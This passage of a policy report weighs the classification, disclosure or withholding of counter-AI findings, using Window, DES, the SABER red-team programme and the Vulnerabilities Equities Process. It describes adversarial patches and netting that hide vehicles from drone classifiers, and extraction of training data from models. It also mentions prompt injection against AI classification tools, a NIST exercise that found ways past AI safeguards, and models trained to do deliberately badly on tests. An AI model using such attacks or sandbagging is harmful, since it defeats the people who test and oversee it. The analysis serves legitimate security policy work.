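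| Finding | Works on both sides? | Does the defence reveal it? | New to the adversary? | Could the adversary fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general way to compute patches | Often, with tuning | Yes | No | Only in part |
| A disguise missing from both sides' training data | Probably | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, by retraining |
| A quirk of one American model | Uncertain | Yes | Probably | Yes, if its model has it |
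| A limit on what an agent may do | No specific attack | No | No | Does not apply |

Only the disguise has a good chance of meeting all four conditions, but an adversary can easily think of a cheap disguise too. A quirk of one American model may well deserve secrecy, but mainly to protect the model, which is not the reason the committee gave.

### Window and Düppel

Governments have faced the same problem with older technology. By 1942 British researchers knew that strips of metal foil, cut to half the wavelength of an enemy radar and dropped from aircraft, would fill its screen with false echoes. They called the strips Window. The government's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, pointed out that Germany could copy Window at once and use it in a new bombing campaign against Britain. Britain's air defence commanders succeeded in delaying its use until July 1943.

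The Royal Air Force first used the strips over Hamburg. German searchlights wandered, guns fired at random, and night fighters failed to find the bombers. The RAF lost only 12 of 791 bombers on the first night, or 1.5%. The raids continued for over a week and killed more than 40,000 civilians. German scientists recognised the strips immediately, because they had developed the same thing, called Düppel, and held it back for the same reason. The Luftwaffe dropped its own version over Britain in October 1943.

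The first premise was true here, since foil worked on the radars of both countries. The third was false, and for more than a year each side protected a secret that the other already had. The fourth was partly true. Within months, the Germans recovered some of their defences by sending fighters to wherever the foil was thickest and adding equipment to their radars to counteract it.

The delay still helped Britain somewhat. By mid-1943 its night fighters were getting new radar with a much shorter wavelength that commanders expected to work despite German foil. Germany also had too few bombers left to make much use of foil. Holding back a weapon can therefore make sense even if the adversary knows about it, as long as the holder uses the time to fix its own weakness.

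The parallel with AI is loose in several ways. Foil of the right length reflects radio waves regardless of who built the radar, while an attack on a model depends on what that model learned. Using foil also reveals the method immediately, since it falls to the ground in huge quantities, but an adversary may never notice that a pattern on a roof has fooled its software. Finally, the British and German commanders were deciding whether to use a weapon, while the committee was advising on whether to publish research, and a government can combine secrecy, publication and use of an attack in different ways.

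### The DES cipher

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, is a better precedent for the committee's argument. IBM designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which passes the data through eight small tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. The tables were public, but IBM and NSA did not explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in them.

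One reason was an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a fixed way, and looks for output differences that occur more often than they should. For any given difference between two inputs, an S-box has 32 possible input pairs and 16 possible output differences. If the pairs were spread evenly, each output difference would occur twice. An S-box in which one of them occurs 20 times leaks information about the key. IBM's designers allowed each output difference to occur no more than eight times.

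The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack, called differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. It broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, but DES resisted it unusually well. Breaking the full DES cipher this way takes 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) chosen messages, and even small changes to its S-boxes would have made the task far easier. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked on many ciphers, which would have reduced the American lead in cryptography.

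All four premises appear to have been true for about 15 years. The attack worked on other countries' ciphers, the design rules would have revealed it, public researchers did not know it, and designers who learned of it could have chosen better tables. The designers of DES also published the defence without the reasons for it, so everyone who used DES was protected against the attack, including people who had never heard of it.

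An Air Force team would find this hard to repeat. IBM's table of numbers was a nearly complete defence against the attack, but no comparable table makes an image classifier safe. A hardened model's behaviour can also reveal what its developers trained it to resist. In the 1970s few people outside governments studied ciphers, whereas thousands of papers on attacking AI now appear every few years, so a technique is much less likely to stay undiscovered for 15 years.

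DES also shows how narrow the benefit of one secret can be. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about a sixteenth as many messages as differential cryptanalysis. The S-boxes offered no special protection against Matsui's attack. The cipher's short key was a greater weakness. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another.

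### Battle reserve models

Right after its advice on classification, the committee told the Air Force to consider "battle reserve" models. It did not explain the term, which resembles the *war reserve modes* of military radar. In peacetime, foreign ships, aircraft and satellites record a radar's signals, and engineers use the recordings to build jammers and program receivers that warn pilots when the radar is tracking them. A radar may therefore have extra frequencies or pulse patterns that its operators do not transmit in the open until a war begins. The adversary then faces a signal it has not recorded, and its jammers and warning receivers may not work properly until its engineers adapt them.

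A reserve model would follow the same plan. The Air Force would train a second recognition model, keep it off deployed drones, and load it when a conflict starts. Until then, the adversary could not query the model, capture it in a crashed drone, or repaint vehicles and watch how it responds. Even an adversary that had stolen the everyday model's weights would not have the reserve model's weights.

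The comparison with radar weakens because attacks on one AI model often work on another, whereas a jammer built for one frequency may have no effect on a different one. In RAND's small test, even an attacker with neither the training data nor the model's design left the model of little use. If the reserve model was trained on the same pictures as the one in service, an adversary preparing against the model it can observe might unintentionally prepare against the reserve as well.

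The obvious remedy is to train the two on different data, but RAND's spare models were weaker because they had to split the available data. Zhang and colleagues thought the idea might be worthwhile only if the owner considered theft of the weights likely. The Air Force could vary something else, such as the type of sensor, the learning method or the family of defences. Wang and colleagues recommend treating this kind of diversity as a security goal in its own right, although they did not test whether attacks on one family of defences also work against another.

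A model held in reserve also gets little testing. Engineers can run it on stored video and in closed exercises, but these cover far fewer conditions than daily use would. If it passes all 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and the trials may not include the weather or equipment of the actual war. Operators won't have learned when to distrust it. The radar engineer has a smaller problem, because physics predicts the behavior of a new frequency much better than any theory predicts the behavior of a neural network.

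The reserve model also goes out of date. Retraining it on pictures from the field keeps it current, but if both models are trained on the same poisoned pictures, switching to the reserve won't help. Leaving it untouched avoids that problem, but it may then fail to recognise vehicles that entered service after its training.

The Air Force could test how much protection a reserve model offers before relying on it. A red team would prepare its best attacks using the model in service and any public models it wanted, but without access to the reserve. Engineers would then try those attacks once on the reserve in a closed test. If only 5% of them worked, keeping the reserve secret would provide substantial protection. If 80% worked, the reserve would share the weaknesses of the model in service, and the Air Force would have less experience using it.

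## How classification rules apply to counter-AI research

Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the levels of classification that the National Academies committee left unspecified. It is still in force. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published in August by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, cites the order as the source of the rules. None of the notices that ISOO listed up to early November 2026 announces a replacement.

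### The levels and the damage test

The order sets three classification levels based on how much harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak. *Confidential* means damage to national security, *Secret* means serious damage, and *Top Secret* means exceptionally grave damage. The order has no scale for distinguishing these degrees of damage, so two officials may choose different levels for the same fact.

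An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has *original classification authority*, the power to classify something for the first time.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories.
4. The official expects a leak to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

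Counter-AI research fits three of the categories: weapons systems and military operations, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security. A report that a drone's model fails to detect trucks under pale netting fits all three. Almost any military finding about AI fits at least one, so the other conditions matter more.

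The second condition excludes most published research. The government can't use the order to classify a paper that a university team wrote with its own money, or a company's tests of its own chatbot. It can classify the same findings if an Air Force laboratory or contractor produces them.

The damage test requires officials to justify secrecy. An official might argue that a leak would let an adversary retrain its ship-recognition model to resist an American attack, which is hard to maintain if the adversary already knows the attack. But the official doesn't have to write this reasoning down. The document needs only a concise reason, which can be little more than the classification category, so a later reader may be unable to tell whether anyone considered what the adversary already knew.

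Under the order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, and if they doubt the level, they should choose the lower one. These rules favour openness when a foreign laboratory may already have had the same idea, although nobody can enforce the first in court. Officials also must not classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. The Air Force therefore can't classify a poor test result merely to spare the manufacturer, but such a result usually also reveals a weakness, which is a legitimate reason to classify it.

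An official who classifies research must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official can't set an earlier date, the standard period is 10 years, with a maximum of 25 in most cases. Ten years is a long time for a model that engineers retrain every few weeks. The official could instead end the secrecy when the model leaves service. But a successor trained on similar pictures may have the same weakness, so someone would have to test it first.

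### Classification guides

Original classification authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials who have received it in writing. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an Air Force notice from August 2026 counted hundreds of such officials. An engineer testing a drone is unlikely to be one of them and would normally practise *derivative classification*, which means applying somebody else's classification decision when copying or summarising classified information, or marking new information according to a guide.

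A *security classification guide* lists the facts about a programme and says which are secret, and at what level. An official responsible for the programme, or the agency's senior security official, has to approve it personally. Agencies were using more than 2,000 guides when Barack Obama signed the order in 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned against excessive secrecy. An invented guide for a reconnaissance drone might include these lines:

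| Fact | Marking |
|---|---|
| The drone uses AI to find vehicles | Unclassified |
| The share of vehicles that the model misses | Secret until the model leaves service |
| The coverings that make it miss most vehicles | Secret for 10 years |

An engineer who writes a report on this drone marks each portion separately. Under the order, if only a small part is classified, the engineer should move it to an addendum where practicable. A blue team could then describe its repair method in an unclassified report and put the failure rates in a Secret addendum.

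Guides work less well for discoveries, because the people who write them can list only the facts they expect. Under the order, a contractor or grant holder who finds something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Suppose a university team with an Air Force grant finds that a pattern designed for a public model also hides trucks from a military drone. The team may have to wait a month before it knows whom it can tell. RAND's researchers estimated that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop, which could be less time than the agency takes to decide.

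The Air Force notice reported high classification error rates and frequent overclassification. In October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, ordered a trial of AI-aided tools for classifying documents. The Air Force is in charge of the trial, and a first version is due by early April 2027. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which could make the treatment of similar AI findings more consistent. If the tools use language models, they may be vulnerable to prompt injection through the documents they read.

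People with access to secret information can challenge its classification, and the order forbids retaliation against them. The highest level of appeal below the president is a panel of senior officials, which also hears the public's requests to release documents. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, according to ISOO, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A challenge is therefore unlikely to get a finding about AI declassified while it is still current.

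### Basic research and combined facts

The order bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". Tramèr's theorem, which shows that robust detectors imply robust classifiers, is the kind of result this rule protects. The rule offers much less protection to an Air Force project on defeating enemy drones, because the project exists for national security reasons. An official must still satisfy the damage test before classifying information from that project.

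An official may also classify a *compilation* of unclassified facts if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal tests for classification and that the separate facts do not reveal. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's brochure gives a drone camera's resolution, a news photograph shows roughly how high the drone flies, and an engineer has mentioned in a talk which public model the software is based on. An adversary could combine these facts to work out which model to attack and how large a printed pattern must be for the camera to see it. A government report that combines them could be Secret even though every fact in it comes from a public source.

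Test results raise the same problem. One picture of a missed truck may reveal nothing, but 2,000 pictures marked "found" or "missed" may show that the drone fails whenever there is netting. This rule protects only the government's own compilation, however, and marking an American report does not stop an adversary from collecting the same public facts.

### Restrictions on unclassified research

American policy once aimed to keep science either secret or open, with nothing in between. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, responded to fears that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology. A 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences had found that universities and open scientific communication played only a minor part in that transfer. The directive therefore said that *fundamental research*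 should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before awarding the money.

Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The Pentagon later restated the policy in a memo on contracted research, which AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces. (AAU is the Association of American Universities.)

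Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains to staff that research does not qualify as fundamental if there are limits on sharing the results or on access by foreign nationals. An agency can therefore take work outside the directive, without classifying it, by writing such limits into the contract. The directive also makes an exception for restrictions in other laws. The commentary *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* identified a loophole in the directive's wording and in the memo that accompanied it to the Cabinet.

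Several separate restrictions can apply to unclassified work on counter-AI:

- *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is government information that needs protection under a law, regulation or policy but is not classified. People don't need a security clearance to see it, but they do need a lawful government purpose, and their computers have to meet security standards.
- *Distribution statements* are labels on the Pentagon's technical documents that say who may receive them. Statement A allows anybody to have the document. Others limit it to, for example, government agencies and their contractors.
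- *Export controls* limit the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical data to foreigners. Showing controlled data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed" export and require a licence. Published research is generally exempt.

These restrictions have different purposes, so satisfying one does not satisfy the others. An unclassified file describing a drone's recognition software may still be CUI and carry a restrictive distribution statement, and an engineer may need an export licence to show it to a foreign colleague, even in the same office.

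CUI is especially confusing. Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* reports that contractors often struggle to work out what it covers and that agencies' requirements vary. In September 2026, ISOO told agencies to specify in every contract involving CUI which information from the agency is CUI, how the contractor should identify CUI in the material it produces, and how the contractor can challenge a designation. This should help companies that test military models, because much of what they need to mark will be their own results.

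Congress can tighten the rules without classifying anything. In 2001 the university association COGR complained that Congress had removed all satellites, even research satellites, and their related data from the Commerce Department's export system. Defence legislation for 2025 barred Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, according to AAU, and the 2026 legislation extended the restrictions. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that the administration also wants automated security checks on research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects. These measures control who takes part in research but still allow the results to be published.

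Since 2014 Britain has had three classification levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers most of the government's routine information, and more delicate material at that level is marked "Sensitive". A drone's maintenance record that is CUI in the United States, and so unclassified, might therefore be Official-Sensitive in Britain, which is a marking within its classification system. Whoever creates the information in Britain also chooses its initial level, and need not be an official with original classification authority. If Britain gives the United States a secret report on a drone's weaknesses, the American order requires at least equivalent protection and presumes that a leak would cause damage.

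### SABER's security rules

DARPA's SABER programme, whose red team attacks self-driving vehicles and drones in field exercises, shows how these rules combine. Its existence, schedule and scoring formula are public, and Kitware could announce its contract in a press release. Bastian's slides for bidders carry Statement A, so anyone may read them. They also show two "tear lines" in the programme, one for CUI and one for classified work. The term comes from reports laid out so that a reader could tear off the less secret part and pass it on.

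In its call for bids on SABER, DARPA expects contractors to work with unclassified information, controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Secret information. The classification guide that separates them is itself CUI. DARPA sent it only to eligible organisations that asked for it by 31 March 2025 and supplied an assessment of their computer security. Before passing the guide to a subcontractor, the lead contractor had to check that the subcontractor's computers met the standards for CUI. The public therefore can't see which facts about SABER are secret, and an outside researcher can't check whether a planned paper would overlap with them.

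SABER's lead contractor had to be an American organisation with at least three key managers who were US citizens with Secret clearances. Its team needed a plan to have enough approved buildings within 90 days of the award, and had to show that it could get a Secret computer system approved in the same period. DARPA added that the lead contractor must be able to store Secret data before the award. One bidder warned that approval for a new secure facility can take more than six months. The first exercise begins in the fifth month, so a company without an approved facility might miss the start of it.

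Everybody at the exercises needs a Secret clearance or higher. Permanent residents may work on other parts of the programme, but not on anything CUI or classified. CUI does not normally require citizenship, so SABER's rule is stricter than usual. DARPA expects contractors to do a good amount of the research in unclassified settings between exercises. For instance, an engineer could use an unclassified computer to improve a method for printing patches, then use a separate Secret computer to tune a patch to a particular drone.

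University researchers asked whether they could do fundamental research in SABER without restrictions on publication. DARPA replied that SABER is not fundamental research and that DARPA must review and approve any publication in advance. This requirement covers unclassified papers too. A professor who developed a general method using only public images would still need DARPA's permission to publish it. NSDD-189 does not protect this work because the contract does not fund fundamental research.

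Bidders could describe their experience with techniques classified above Secret, but the programme excludes the techniques themselves. This lets more people take part and makes the results easier to share among those with Secret clearances. It also prevents the red team from trying any attack that the government classifies as Top Secret. If an adversary has found the same attack, the exercises will underestimate the danger.

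SABER's rules also show why defensive testing is hard to separate from offence. DARPA told bidders that a means of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones was "certainly within scope", and it wanted attacks that work against a variety of systems. The expected users include the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command, which both defends and attacks networks. A tool that designs patches for testing an American drone could also design them for a foreign one if its users had a suitable stand-in model.

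Repairing the American drone therefore removes only one reason for the official writing the guide to keep a tool secret. A leak could still help an adversary protect its own drones, so the tool may stay Secret even after every system it was built to test is safe.

### Five examples

The table illustrates how an official might treat five items. The items are invented, and the real answers would depend on the programme's guide.

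| Item | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A general algorithm for computing patches | Unclassified | It concerns no particular military system, and similar ones are public |
| A public model's score on a public image collection | Unclassified | Anybody can repeat the test |
| A fielded drone's failure rate | CUI or Secret | It reveals a weapon's capability |
| A working attack on that drone | Secret or higher | An adversary could use it immediately |
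| A model trained on Secret pictures | Secret until an official decides otherwise | Its weights may reveal something about the pictures |

Small changes can move an item to another row. If a SABER contractor writes the algorithm, it may still be unclassified, but DARPA must approve it before publication. If engineers run the public test on the drone's own model, the score is information about a weapon and may need the same protection as the failure rate, even though every picture in the test is public.

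The government can also keep the test itself secret. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models (quoted in Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The results determine which models qualify for a voluntary government review before release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the test questions. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test measures what the government thinks it does.

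The classification of a failure rate depends mostly on how detailed it is. If a report says only that a drone misses 7% of vehicles, an adversary has little to act on, and an official might mark the figure CUI. If the report adds that the drone misses 3% of bare vehicles and 90% of those under pale netting, the adversary knows to buy pale netting, and the official might mark those figures Secret. The attack itself could be classified above Secret if it also worked on an adversary's drones and the United States planned to use it in a war, but SABER could then no longer test it.

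### Models trained on secret data

The last item in the table is the hardest, because the rules for derivative classification suit documents better than models. An analyst who summarises a Secret report has to mark the summary Secret if it contains the secret facts. A model's weights are a kind of summary of its training data, but nobody can go through them line by line and mark the secret ones. An official can't assume that training has removed the secrets, because DARPA's call for bids lists the extraction of sensitive information about training data among the known attacks.

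A March 2026 notice from ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information or CUI into AI systems that are connected to the internet or other networks without the necessary approval. It also directs agencies to involve their security and technology staff in deciding which systems may hold such information. The notice does not cover how to classify a trained model. The cautious approach is to give the model the highest classification level of any of its training data until an official with original classification authority decides otherwise.

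Classifying a whole model because some of its training data is classified can make the model harder to use. Suppose engineers train a model on a million public photographs and then fine-tune it on 200 Secret ones. The Secret photographs are 0.02% of the total, but the whole model becomes Secret. Every drone that carries it then contains Secret information, which affects who can repair the drone, where the unit can store it, and what happens after a crash. Encryption helps protect the weights in a captured drone, but the drone has to decrypt them to use them.

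Officials need to decide separately whether the model's answers are classified. An answer such as "truck at this crossroads" may reveal nothing about the Secret photographs, just as an analyst with a clearance can give an unclassified answer to a simple question. Thousands of answers might reveal more. An official could let users without a clearance see the answers but limit the number of queries and withhold the model's confidence scores.

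Engineers can avoid part of the problem by planning for it before training. They could put a model trained only on public pictures in the drones and keep the fine-tuned one at a secure base, although the drones would then do worse on the vehicles that appear only in the Secret pictures. They could also ask a red team to try to extract the training data, and give the results to the official who sets the classification level. A successful extraction would be a strong reason to keep the model Secret, while a failed one would be weaker evidence for releasing it, because a better attack might succeed later and the Air Force can't recall weights that an adversary has already copied.

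Even a model trained entirely on unclassified pictures may need protection under the rule on compilations. Its labels might include 40 types of foreign vehicle that all appear in public photographs, but the complete list could still show an adversary which vehicles the Air Force is looking for and which it has not yet trained the model to find.

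## Deciding whether to fix, share or hold back a weakness

Classification rules determine who may know about a weakness, but the government still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose engineers find that pale netting hides trucks from an Air Force drone's recognition model. The supplier also sells a civilian version to ports, and an adversary has adapted its own model from the same open-weight model that the supplier used. Tests suggest that the netting works against all three. The government could quietly retrain its own model, tell the supplier, publish a warning, or keep the finding secret so that American forces can hide their trucks under netting in a war.

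Quietly retraining the model protects the drones but leaves the ports exposed. The supplier could fix the model for all its customers, but anyone who obtains both the old and new versions may work out what changed by comparing them. A public warning reaches everyone, including the adversary, who can then retrain too. Saying nothing saves the trick for wartime, unless the adversary has already thought of it.

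### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

For flaws in ordinary software, American officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome, such as the NSA's interest in reading foreign messages or the Treasury's in keeping banks safe. The United States Government (2017) set out the rules in an unclassified charter. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House released the charter amid concern about hoarding flaws, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools that attackers then used on a large scale. One of those tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017.

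The process begins when an agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor is already aware of it. The agency submits the flaw to the NSA, which runs the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or restricting it. Other agencies normally have five business days to declare a stake. A board representing ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, then tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, officials aim to tell the vendor within seven business days. The board reconsiders restricted flaws every year.

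Disclosure is the default unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether the vendor would issue a patch that users would install. It weighs these factors against how useful the flaw is for operations and whether other methods would get the same result. It also considers the damage to American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

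Besides disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret, the board can limit how agencies use it, publish protective advice without describing it, or inform parts of the US and allied governments at a classified level. Flaws found in open, unclassified, government-sponsored research don't have to go through the process, but the secretariat must be told about them. Agreements with companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government may disclose.

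Outsiders can see little of how the board applies these criteria. In its first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. The office did not publish the number withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of flaws was disclosed.

### When there is no patch

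The drone's problem with netting could go through this process, because engineers can describe it and retraining could fix it. A weakness common to a whole class of models is a much poorer fit. Researchers have known for years that printed patterns can fool image classifiers, so that general weakness doesn't count as newly discovered. A particular pattern that works on a particular model could still qualify. Prompt injection might not, because the charter excludes the misuse of available features, and following written instructions is a feature of language models.

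It may also be unclear whom to tell. The original developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that others have adapted. If the weakness is in Alibaba's Qwen, telling the vendor means telling a Chinese company. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days. The US government could warn American users directly, but a warning to hundreds of companies would probably reach the adversary too.

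When a weakness can't be patched, much of the usual reason for disclosing it disappears. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop for experts from industry, universities and government. It notes that fixing an AI vulnerability may require expensive retraining or may be impossible. Operators may then knowingly leave a vulnerable system online and try to limit the damage. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a vulnerability. For example, sunglasses make face recognition harder, but people have ordinary reasons to wear them.

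Most participants thought that organisations should try to extend existing cybersecurity procedures to AI, share information about attacks, and ask regulators to clarify how their rules apply. They did not propose a separate disclosure system. One difficulty is that AI vulnerabilities can be short-lived or local. If an organisation retrains its model every week, or runs a slightly different version on each device, an attack or repair that works on one version may fail on another.

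In June 2025 an executive order required the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing procedures by November. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 called for agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies where appropriate. Neither document settles what officials should do about a weakness that also exists in an adversary's models.

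A government can also withhold findings for reasons other than danger. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get round the safeguards of several AI systems during a two-day NIST exercise in October 2024. NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Some vendors could act on the results because company representatives attended the exercise, but other organisations that had built products on Meta's Llama, one of the models tested, could not.

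When a weakness has no patch, publishing advice without details is more promising than full disclosure or silence. For example, telling operators not to rely on a single camera helps them even if nobody can repair the model.

### When to use a secret weakness

If the government holds a weakness back, it also has to choose when to use it. Using it may reveal it, but waiting gives the other side time to find and fix it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of this choice. The holder knows how much is at stake this year and how likely different stakes are in future years, but not when a crisis will come. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the capability whenever the stakes reach it. The capability's value, V, is

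V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average stake in the years when they do. S, or stealth, is the chance that the capability still works a year after use. P, or persistence, is the chance that it still works after a year without use. The discount, w, reduces the value of gains that come later. The first half of the formula covers years when the holder uses the capability, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

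V = pG / ( 1 − wP + pw(P − S) )

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, like the roll of a die, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.2. With a threshold of 4, the holder acts in half of all years, for an average gain of 5. If P = 0.95, V is 2.5/0.4825, or 5.18. The same calculation for other thresholds and values of P gives these results:

| Threshold | V if P = 0.95 | V if P = 0.8 | V if P = 0.5 |
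|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (use at once) | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 4.57 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 5.04 | **4.69** | 4.11 |
| 4 | **5.18** | 4.55 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.99 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 2.70 | 1.68 |

The best threshold falls from 4 to 3 to 2 as persistence falls. At P = 0.5, waiting is worth little more than using the capability at once. A holder who lowers the threshold to match loses only 17% of the original value, while one who keeps it at 4 loses 30%.

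Wars are much rarer than a high roll of a die, and their stakes are much higher. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold is 16 when P is 0.95 or 0.8, and 4 when P is 0.5. Faster rediscovery therefore weakens the case for waiting, but a military that expects one decisive conflict may still have reason to wait.

Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence. In Axelrod and Iliev's results for P = 0.8, raising S from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because a capability that survives use doesn't need saving. They apply this to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, but it stayed hidden for 17 months, so early use made sense. A painted pattern that fools an adversary's software without being noticed might also have high stealth, but netting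 on every truck would not.

The model leaves out the danger to the holder's own systems. One way to include it is to subtract a penalty, c, for each year in which the weakness still works on both sides' systems, which replaces pG with pG − c in the second formula. At P = 0.95 on the original die, a penalty of 1 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 3 and V from 5.18 to 3.36, and a penalty of 2 lowers them to 2 and 1.88. Most of this penalty disappears if the holder can fix its own systems without revealing the weakness, as the designers of the DES cipher did, but it remains for an image classifier with no known fix.

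The numbers the model needs are hard to obtain. Soon after its publication, a University of Kent blog post criticised it for requiring users to guess probabilities and measure things that may be unmeasurable, such as an attack's effect. That is a good reason not to use the model to calculate a date for an attack, but the formula is still useful for seeing which way a change in persistence or stealth should move the decision.

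### How quickly others find the same flaw

Older estimates of persistence varied. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, which implies a P of about 0.98 per year. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated that people find 15–20% of them at least twice within a year.

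The studies used different kinds of data, which may explain part of the gap. If rediscovery were the only way to lose a capability, the best threshold on the original die would be 4 using the browser and RAND figures, and 3 using the estimate from Herr's team.

AI has since made searching for flaws much cheaper. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which companies and public bodies use AI to find and repair flaws. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the project uncovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

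These figures suggest that P has fallen for ordinary software, though they don't measure rediscovery. If one group of searchers has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in a year, P is 0.95. It falls to 0.81 with four such groups working independently, and to 0.51 with 13. Real groups often use similar tools and look in the same places, so their chances are not independent. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching would lower persistence and lead holders to use their capabilities sooner. A government worried about losing its stockpile might therefore attack earlier instead of disclosing more.

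Persistence can vary widely among weaknesses in AI. It is low for a quirk of one model, which may disappear at the next retraining before anyone notices it, and high for a weakness shared by all image classifiers, though keeping that kind secret has little benefit.

### The dispute over cryptography in December 2026

AI models have also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. A government faces the same choice with these as with a flaw in a shared AI model, because rival countries rely on many of the same public encryption methods.

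In an early case, Anthropic disclosed on 28 July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The finding cut the estimated effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb, and HAWK's developers withdrew the proposal the next day. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* states that the findings did not affect any systems in use, so disclosing them carried little risk.

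Later findings concerned encryption that people already depend on. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress toward breaking it. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had been going on since the summer. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

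The administration asked the companies to pause, but accounts of the request differ. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to continue only through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. Both may be accurate if the pause applied to everyone outside those teams.

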